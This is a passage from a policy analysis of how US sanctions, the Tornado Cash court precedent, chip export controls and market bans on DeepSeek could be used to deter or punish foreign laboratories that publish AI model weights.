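The US Treasury can freeze the assets of a foreign company that publishes weights and forbid Americans to deal with it, but has much less power over the published file. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program that the Treasury sanctioned in 2022 and removed from its sanctions list in 2025 after losing in court.

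### How blocking sanctions work

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An executive order sets out which conduct can lead to sanctions, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds targets to its list of Specially Designated Nationals.

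A listed company still owns its property but cannot use it. If an American customer owed Moonshot $100,000 when OFAC listed the company, the customer would have to pay the money into a frozen account. Americans must also generally stop doing business with a listed company, according to OFAC's notices in the Federal Register (2026). The ban applies to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised in the United States, and anyone in the country. OFAC can fine people who break the rules unknowingly, and those who break them wilfully face up to 20 years in prison. The block also extends automatically to any company in which listed parties own at least half.

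Foreign banks and hosting companies mostly fall outside these rules, but the Treasury can threaten to sanction them too. Few international banks can do without dollars. The Treasury has warned that anyone who helps Iran launder money or evade sanctions risks losing access to the American financial system. In 2026 OFAC warned banks about five Chinese refineries it had sanctioned for buying Iranian oil. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the resulting dispute with Beijing over how far American sanctions should reach. With a similar threat, the Treasury could make a cloud company in Singapore choose between serving a sanctioned laboratory and keeping its own dollar accounts.

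### Sanctions on a program

Tornado Cash hides the path of payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network with public records. A user deposits a fixed amount in a shared pool and later uses a secret code to withdraw the same amount to a different address. Observers can see both transactions but cannot easily connect them. Tornado Cash uses smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on Ethereum. In 2020 the developers gave up control of at least 20 of these contracts, including the pools. Nobody has been able to change or remove them since, according to the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

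Some people used Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy, including one who wanted to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. North Korea's Lazarus Group used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. On 8 August 2022 OFAC added the project's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. Three months later it issued a new designation that described Tornado Cash as an organisation run by the holders of its token, TORN. OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

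On the day of the first designation, GitHub removed the project's code and suspended several contributors' accounts, which was more than OFAC required. A note on *OFAC FAQ 1077* explains that OFAC treated the contracts running on Ethereum as property, but not their source code. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching, with EFF's support.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in September. Five days later, according to JD Supra, OFAC issued guidance that seemed to address part of their complaint. Americans could copy the code, put it online and teach from it, "absent additional facts", according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. They still could not use the contracts to move money. GitHub restored the code later that month, at first as read-only.

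### How much use fell

The sanctions drove most users away from Tornado Cash even though its code kept running. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that transactions fell by about 72% and stayed low. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?* reports that deposits fell by about 90% within two months, then stayed at roughly a quarter of their earlier pace for two and a half years. Bitquery sells blockchain data, but its longer-run figure is close to the one in the staff report. Cryptocurrency markets also fell in 2022, but that decline began months earlier and cannot explain such a sudden change.

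The people with the most to lose left Tornado Cash first. Among them were relayers, intermediaries whom users often pay to send withdrawals on their behalf, and seven of the ten largest never returned. The builders who assemble transactions into Ethereum's blocks were less cautious, and most blocks remained open to Tornado Cash. Some large builders began to exclude its transactions after a district judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, which suggests that they had doubted the Treasury's authority. The builders who kept including them do not seem to have done so for money, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees, and Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to principle.

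The pools also remained useful to people who kept using them. Unclaimed deposits obscure the source of each withdrawal, and the value of those deposits rose above its earlier level in all but the largest pool.

Sanctions would probably reduce the use of published weights less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash. A mixer hides each user among the others, so each user who leaves weakens the protection for the rest, whereas a model works equally well however many people use it. But very large models depend on hosts, which, like relayers, have names, bank accounts and businesses to protect. The sanctions on Tornado Cash suggest that large American hosts would drop a sanctioned developer's model quickly, while a few hosts committed to open software would keep offering it for as long as the law was unclear.

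### *Van Loon* and the end of the sanctions

The users lost in the district court but won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on 26 November 2024. Their case depended on whether the immutable contracts were "property". IEEPA does not define the word, so Judge Willett relied on its ordinary meaning, something a person can own. An owner has some control over a thing and can keep others from using it. Nobody could control the immutable contracts or keep others from using them, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

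OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature". The Treasury argued that a smart contract was a standing offer to the public, and the district judge had compared it to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine's owner can restock or unplug it, while these programs had no owner a user could make an agreement with. He considered the programs tools that people used to perform a service, not services themselves, because they involved no human effort.

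The ruling was narrow. It did not protect contracts that developers could still alter, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) treats the difference between alterable and unalterable contracts as the ruling's main lesson for programmers. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, or whether it had an "interest" in the contracts. The users had not appealed the district court's rejection of their First Amendment claim.

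The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Deposits rose 69% the following month, and July 2026 was the busiest month in the program's history, although about two thirds of that month's deposits went into the pool for the smallest amounts. Bitquery still counts a third fewer users than before the sanctions.

The criminal cases against the developers continued after the removal. In August 2023 prosecutors had charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with offences including money laundering and sanctions violations, and OFAC had listed Semenov personally. A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Both men's cases were still open in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash on Ethereum*.

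Storm's conviction concerned running a business that moved money, and he disputes that he ran one. A laboratory that sells access to its model would be in a somewhat similar position, because it provides a continuing service. Prosecutors would have a weaker case against a laboratory that only publishes weights.

### Are published weights property?

Weights are more likely than the immutable contracts to count as property. OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights, and the developer may hold copyright in the weights, though this is disputed. Moonshot also has contractual rights under K3's licence. If a large host owed it money for permission to sell access to the model, that money would plainly be property that OFAC could freeze.

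It is harder to say whether Moonshot has an interest in a copy on someone else's computer. Moonshot cannot withdraw that copy, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not withdraw the pools. But whoever holds the copy can delete it or refuse to share it, so it has an owner in a way that the pools did not. A court would have to decide what interest Moonshot retained, which is close to the question Willett left open.

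A developer could weaken OFAC's case by giving up its rights to the model. If Moonshot published its next model with no licence conditions and disclaimed any copyright, OFAC would struggle to identify a foreign interest in an American's copy. A threat of sanctions might therefore encourage developers to release weights under looser licences, which would remove one of the few ways to influence hosts after a release.

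Other courts may disagree with *Van Loon*, which binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Congress could settle the matter with a new law, as Judge Willett suggested when he acknowledged that IEEPA predates the modern internet.

### The exemption for informational materials

Even if weights are property, IEEPA may not allow the president to stop Americans from downloading them. Since 1988 the law has barred presidents from regulating, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to cover these materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The law's non-exhaustive list includes publications, films, photographs, news feeds and CD-ROMs.

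No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify for IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. A developer could argue that a weights file is information, and that CD-ROMs carried programs as well as text when Congress added them to the exemption. The best precedents are two 2020 rulings in which federal judges blocked restrictions that the first Trump administration had imposed on TikTok under IEEPA. The government said it was regulating business transactions, but the judges found that the restrictions would indirectly stop people from exchanging videos and other protected material.

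The Treasury could answer that weights differ from videos because people run them rather than watch them. OFAC's regulations for several sanctions programmes also deny the exemption to software subject to export controls. But published software usually falls outside those controls, so this exclusion might not apply to open weights. The Commerce Department could change that by narrowing its own exemption for published material, which would also strengthen the Treasury's position.

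Even if the exemption covered weights, the Treasury would keep considerable power over the developer, because OFAC applies the exemption only to material that already exists. An American might therefore be free to download K3, and perhaps to pay for a licence to it, but not to finance Moonshot's next model or supply computing power for it.

### Sanctioning the company instead

OFAC could list a company such as Moonshot or Z.ai without treating a file as property. Each is clearly a foreign company, whereas OFAC had to argue that Tornado Cash's scattered token holders formed an organisation. IEEPA is poorly suited to American developers, because the declared emergency must concern a largely foreign threat and the sanctioned property must involve a foreign interest. It is also of little use against an anonymous uploader, since OFAC needs a name, or at least an account, to list.

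The Treasury would still need a legal basis to list the company. One of the executive orders behind the Tornado Cash designation covers certain malicious cyber activity and "material" or "technological support" for it. Officials might argue that a laboratory supports hackers by publishing a model that the hackers later use. But officials would have to wait for an attack, and the laboratory's link to it would be weaker than that of a mixer that handled the stolen money. The president could better deter a release by issuing a new order beforehand to make publishing specified models a ground for sanctions. A foreign company operating abroad could not invoke the First Amendment against such an order, but American hosts and researchers could.

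If OFAC listed the company, Hugging Face would have to close its account, American cloud providers would have to drop it as a customer, and Nvidia and AMD could not help prepare its next model for release. Other people might still lawfully repost the existing weights, if OFAC treated them as it did Tornado Cash's source code. Many American hosts would probably remove the weights anyway, as GitHub did with that code. The company could still publish through a Chinese repository.

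### The October 2026 designations

On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities for conduct related to AI, but the offence was theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to a personal account. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He sought support from MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a start-up programme, and promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's infrastructure in China. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus provided seed money in return for a stake. The State Department sanctioned both firms and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus.

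A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal and Ding is appealing his conviction.

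The US government imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which became law in January 2023 and requires it to sanction foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) lists the penalties for the MiraclePlus funds. OFAC froze their property and banned all transactions with them except imports of goods. It also restricted large loans to them from American banks, banned their foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers within American jurisdiction, and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. Some transactions needed to wind down existing business may continue until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

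A law modelled on PAIPA could cover the release of dangerous weights, and the MiraclePlus case shows that such a law could also reach a laboratory's investors. Venture funds that raise money in dollars might then press laboratories not to publish.

But mandatory sanctions can be slow. The government acted against the five entities more than two and a half years after Ding's arrest. It had first used PAIPA only in February 2026, against a Russian citizen and two companies, as King & Spalding recounts. Officials must first find that someone has committed the offence, and they largely control when they make that finding. A developer would have reason to doubt that a similar law would lead to prompt punishment.

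### A sanctions order against distillation

Bessent's threat to Moonshot in July 2026 also concerned how the company had made its model. The most detailed proposal for sanctioning AI laboratories, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, has the same focus. It responds to Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The article argues that technical defences will keep failing while the Chinese laboratories gain a great deal at almost no risk.

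It proposes to increase the pressure in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department would put the three laboratories on the Entity List.
2. The president would issue an IEEPA order on the misappropriation of American frontier AI. It would stop American cloud companies from providing the laboratories with computing power for training. OFAC could also freeze the assets of executives, researchers and engineers who took part, and of the services that ran the fraudulent accounts.
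3. If the laboratories continued, OFAC would block them entirely. It could then also sanction foreign cloud companies that served them and anyone who diverted American chips to them.

The article recommends a new order over PAIPA because it is unclear whether a model's answers, which any customer can obtain, are trade secrets. It also calls for each step to come with clear conditions for lifting the penalties, such as a verifiable commitment to stop. This would address Pauly's point that targets have little reason to comply if they expect to be punished anyway.

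The harm could be considerable. Businesses and governments that have built Chinese models into their work could face disruption, especially during the later steps. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States cannot refine in significant quantities. The article recommends contingency plans and a focus on documented conduct, but neither would reduce US dependence on those minerals.

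Critics also accuse American laboratories of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet without permission. The article argues that those laboratories can be sued in American courts, that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts, and that the government has an interest in keeping advanced capabilities from China's military. This is a reasonable legal distinction, but it may not persuade governments whose own newspapers and authors are among those complaining.

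Evidence is also a problem. Exchanges with Claude can be counted, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much they improved a laboratory's model. That uncertainty matters less if the offence is using fraudulent accounts than if officials want a penalty in proportion to the harm.

An order imposing sanctions for distillation would be a poorly targeted way to prevent open-weight releases, because distilling a model and releasing its weights are separate acts. The order could slow some releases by making it harder for laboratories to catch up. But a laboratory already under full blocking sanctions for distillation would have little more to lose by publishing its weights, unless the government reserved a further penalty for publication or offered some relief for keeping them private.

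## Can cutting off chips and cloud computing stop a release?

The United States can slow a foreign developer's next model by cutting off its chips, because almost every advanced AI chip depends on American technology, but chip controls cannot stop the developer from publishing a model it has already trained. The broadest current measure, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, limits Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. The rule applies whether or not a company publishes its weights, so it gives developers almost no reason to keep them private.

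### Where the leverage comes from

Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's AI chips in the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory. Other companies build the chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Southeast Asia. A server can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the United States, but it still contains American-designed chips made in factories that need American equipment.

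US export law reaches a server made abroad in two ways. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule can also cover products with no American parts if they were made with certain American technology or equipment. A seller that ignores these rules risks losing access to American technology, which few chip companies could survive.

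### The Entity List

The Entity List applies these controls to particular companies. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company American-controlled goods, software or technology, and the Commerce Department usually refuses one. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list, and a committee of officials from several departments decides whom to add. Listing is narrower than the Treasury's blocking sanctions because it doesn't freeze a company's bank accounts or stop Americans from buying its products.

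A listing works better when the foreign direct product rule also applies to the listed company. Commerce listed the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips until 2020, when Commerce extended the rule to chips made abroad for Huawei.

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, one of the three leading Chinese publishers of open weights, to the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai has since published the weights of several GLM models, including GLM-5.3. The listing was not meant to stop those releases, but they show that a listed laboratory can still train and publish strong models. Because Z.ai is already listed, Commerce also has less left to threaten it with than it has for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

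### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips. BIS had treated rented computing power, like software used over the internet, as outside export controls (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing.

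The new rule controls the supply of chips to such data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone transfers them or changes their use, and suppliers cannot rely on the de minimis rule.

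"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so the threshold is about 760 such GPUs. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 GPUs at the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, but it is enough to run a published one. Nvidia's set-up for Kimi K3 uses 32 H200 chips, so 760 H200s could run 23 copies.

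A company might try to avoid the rule by renting 700 chips at each of 15 sites. But the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, so this would work better for a company serving customers from separate sites than for one training a single large model across all of them.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, as are recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

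Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one may face restrictions on future chips. Suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete certain shipments already on their way.

The Commerce Department's power over chip rentals is still uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The House of Representatives passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would let the department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

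The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around chip controls. The rule does not address publishing weights, and it even removes the export category for closed model weights that Commerce created in January 2025 and never enforced.

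### Megaspeed

On 23 November the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its export blacklist. The best known is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

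Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List without having to prove that anyone had diverted a chip. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited only a "significant risk" of diversion. Commerce could use a similar standard to list a developer in advance, if officials had specific reasons to expect a release that would threaten national security. Court cases and most sanctions laws require more proof, usually of something that has already happened.

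The case also shows how slowly officials can act. They inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, but the listing came 17 months later.

### What has happened so far

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Early in November, before the rule, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Some sellers now reportedly refuse to supply a cloud company that rents any of its chips to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A seller that misjudges a customer could lose its supply of chips, so refusing every doubtful order is safer than counting TPP.

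Owners have put thousands of Nvidia B300 chips up for sale, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects.

The rule was meant to restrain Chinese developers, but for now it has made it slightly cheaper for others to run the models those developers have published. Everyone else can still get the chips, and the price of renting one B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Running Kimi K3 takes at least eight B300s, so the minimum cost fell from about $62 an hour to about $58.

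The effect on those developers is harder to measure. The best evidence is a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date.

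The new rule is unlikely to have caused Z.ai's delay so far. It took effect late in the month, and existing data centres have until February to obtain licences. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, but expected the chip rule to add to it, pushing the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's doubled interval is also a forecast, and it depends on a complete loss of access that has not yet happened. Both companies might benefit if Washington or Beijing believed the rule was hurting them badly.

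Blocking distillation and restricting access to chips probably reinforce each other. Distillation saves computing power, so a developer that can no longer distil needs more chips for the same result, just as chips become harder to rent. If American companies fail to stop developers from distilling their models, the chip rule will matter less.

### Denial affects the next model

Cutting off chips is a form of denial, and it works only while a developer still needs the chips. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect. If it had held the finished model back until December, the rule would not have stopped the release, because uploading a file doesn't require advanced chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model, four days after the rule took effect.

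A delay can still be useful. Suppose each major Moonshot model comes out two months behind the best closed models, as K3.1 Pro did. If Moonshot released a new model every six months, it would be five months behind on average. If it released one every twelve months, it would be eight months behind on average, which would give software companies and hospitals three more months to prepare for each new capability. The real gain could be smaller if other laboratories publish in between, or larger if a developer with fewer chips starts further behind.

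The delay would also make the next cut-off less effective if it led developers to learn to work without American chips.

### Little left to threaten

A government might hope that fear of losing chips would persuade a developer not to publish its weights. This can work only if the developer can keep its chips by not publishing, which is the assurance problem described earlier.

Suppose a developer gains *b* = 10 by publishing and faces total costs of 30, of which 20 fall on it whether or not it publishes. Even if it is certain to be identified and punished, publishing adds only 10 to its costs, which equals its gain, so the threat does not deter it. The table shows how the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer, *q*, rises with the cost it cannot avoid.

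| Cost it bears either way | Cost it avoids by not publishing | *q* needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | more than 33% |
| 10 | 20 | more than 50% |
| 15 | 15 | more than 67% |
| 20 | 10 | even 100% is not enough |

The November rule puts Moonshot near the bottom of this table. Moonshot loses access to rented chips because it is headquartered in China, and so do Chinese companies that have never published any weights. Washington wants to limit China's computing power for military and economic reasons, so the cut-off is credible, but those reasons would also make it hard to believe a promise to restore access in return for keeping weights private.

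The rule might even increase *b*. A laboratory with few chips abroad will struggle to serve foreign customers, but if it publishes the weights, foreign hosts can serve them instead. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, so a Singaporean host that downloads a Chinese model and sells access to its own customers appears to fall outside it. If *b* rose from 10 to 15, even a penalty of 30 that the developer could avoid entirely would need a *q* above 50%.

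### Ways around the controls

Smuggling may already supply China with more than enough chips to train frontier models. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Even a tenth as many would fall within or near the top of Barnett's range for training one frontier model, but the smuggled chips may be spread among many owners.

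The firm's public evidence is suggestive but less conclusive than it claims. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first, so legal trade through Malaysia would also create a gap. The figures also include ordinary servers that need no licence. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The firm sells the more detailed data behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

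Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Domestic chips are a slower way around a cutoff. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 Nvidia H200s in 2026. That would be enough for several large training runs, but Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers. Alibaba says it is relying on its own chips to soften the new rule's long-term effect, but it expects its AI revenue growth to slow next year and recover only by 2028.

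Past controls are a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. American rules were meant to hold Chinese chipmaking at the 14- or 16-nanometre level (a smaller number means a more advanced process), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also says that officials underestimated developers' ability to make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

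Developers can also do more with the chips they have. GLM-5.4 builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, a company without enough chips for a huge model can sometimes publish a smaller one of similar ability, which is also easier for others to run.

### Retaliation

China can answer by withholding goods that the United States needs. On 17 November its commerce ministry promised countermeasures, without naming any, if Washington persisted with the rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August, after American restrictions on other Chinese goods, the ministry tightened controls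 on exports to the United States of drone parts and technology with military uses.

Rare earths would be a stronger weapon for China. Manufacturers need these metals for the magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In late September 2025, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced controls that would cover foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover foreign chips. Each side suspended its new measure in a truce that November.

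According to Faisal, Commerce then added no one to the Entity List for a year, until it listed Megaspeed and the other six companies. The pause is consistent with Beijing's threat having worked, though it may have had other causes. A developer would have reason to lower its estimate of *q*, because Washington might trade away a threatened listing.

A shortage of magnets would also raise *k*, the enforcer's cost of punishing a release.

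### A rule conditional on release

To deter publication, Commerce would have to make access to chips depend on not publishing weights. A rule issued in January 2026 offers a template. Under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell H200-class chips to China and agreed to consider each application if the exporter met certain conditions. One condition in the Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China to half the amount shipped to American customers. Another requires the buyer to screen remote users.

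Commerce could write a similar rule for rented chips, with four main parts:

1. It would name the capabilities that make weights dangerous, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack, and the tests that measure them.
2. A Chinese developer could rent more than 12 million TPP if it agreed not to publish weights that passed those thresholds, and to submit each new model for testing at least 60 days before a release.
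3. If the developer published such weights anyway, its licence would end at once and all licensed data centres would have to cut it off.
4. If it complied, Commerce would renew the licence for the next training run.

Suppose the licence is worth 25 to a developer that gains 10 by publishing. The threat of losing it would deter the developer if *q* exceeded 40%. Commerce could also enforce this condition more easily than a ban on smuggling, because anyone can see whether weights are public.

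The arrangement would give Chinese laboratories the computing power that current policy tries to deny them, which is a serious drawback for Washington. Someone who mainly fears public access to dangerous weights might accept that exchange, but someone who mainly fears China's military would not. American developers would also have to face similar limits, or Beijing could dismiss the condition as protection for American companies against competition.

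Timing would remain a problem even with a conditional licence. A developer could train a model on rented chips, decide it no longer needed them and publish the weights. The threat of losing access would deter release only while the developer valued the chips for its next model more than releasing its current one. Each new domestic chip factory would make the rented chips less valuable to it.

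## What does shutting a model out of markets achieve?

Governments have penalized Chinese publishers of open weights most often by excluding them from markets, but this appears to have done those developers little harm. Most of the measures concern DeepSeek's app, because it sends users' data to China. Anyone who runs the published weights on their own machine avoids that problem, so these measures give a developer no reason to keep its weights private and may give it a reason to publish them.

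### Four kinds of exclusion

A government can exclude a model in four ways:

1. Blocking an app or hosted service cuts users off from the developer's own servers, but they can still use the same model through another host.
2. Barring government use keeps the model off public agencies' computers and leaves private users alone.
3. Barring products built on the model stops customers, usually public agencies, from buying other companies' software that runs on it.
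4. Banning possession makes it an offence to download or keep the weights.

No government appears to have banned possession of an AI model's weights. Senator Hawley's first bill, which would ban Americans from importing Chinese models, comes closest.

### The measures against DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly became popular abroad. Several governments acted within weeks.

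| Government | Date | What it stopped | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The app, by barring DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | Data-protection law |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Use by public agencies and critical infrastructure | Information security |
| Texas, New York, Virginia | 31 January to 11 February 2025 | Use on state devices | Security and privacy |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Use on federal government systems | National security |
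| South Korea | February 2025 | Use on government computers | Data collection and leaks |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the app | Data-protection law |
| United States | 24 July 2026 | Use by federal civilian agencies, including products built on DeepSeek's models | Supply-chain security |

South Korea let downloads of the DeepSeek app resume on 28 April 2025, but the other measures appear to remain in force. Governors imposed the restrictions in American states (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025), while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills.

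These early measures did little to restrict the weights themselves. The Virginia governor's *EO 46*, for example, required state employees and contractors to delete any "application developed by DeepSeek" from government-issued devices and barred such applications from state networks. That wording probably doesn't cover another company's program running DeepSeek's weights. Microsoft began offering R1 from its own data centres on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy acted, so customers worried about Chinese servers already had an alternative.

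DeepSeek responded differently to regulators in South Korea and Italy. The Korean regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and DeepSeek revised its privacy policy to get its app back into the stores. It told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The threat of losing a market can therefore persuade a developer to make a modest change that it can make at any time. Keeping weights private is a larger concession, and a developer cannot make it after releasing them.

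### The Homeland Security order

The broadest measure is an order that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued on 24 July 2026 but published only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, an interagency council studies a supplier and recommends action, and then DHS, the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence can order agencies to stop buying the supplier's products and remove those they have. The intelligence director issued the first public order under the Act in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company (Inside Government Contracts, 2025, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*).

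Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases and remove the company's products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems, where a December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek. An agency that wants an exception must give a compelling justification, such as harm to a critical function, within 60 days, and DHS's cybersecurity agency decides whether to grant it.

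The order also applies to the government's prime contractors and their subcontractors (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). A standard contract clause forbids them to supply a banned product or use one in performing the contract (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*). Other businesses and private individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*).

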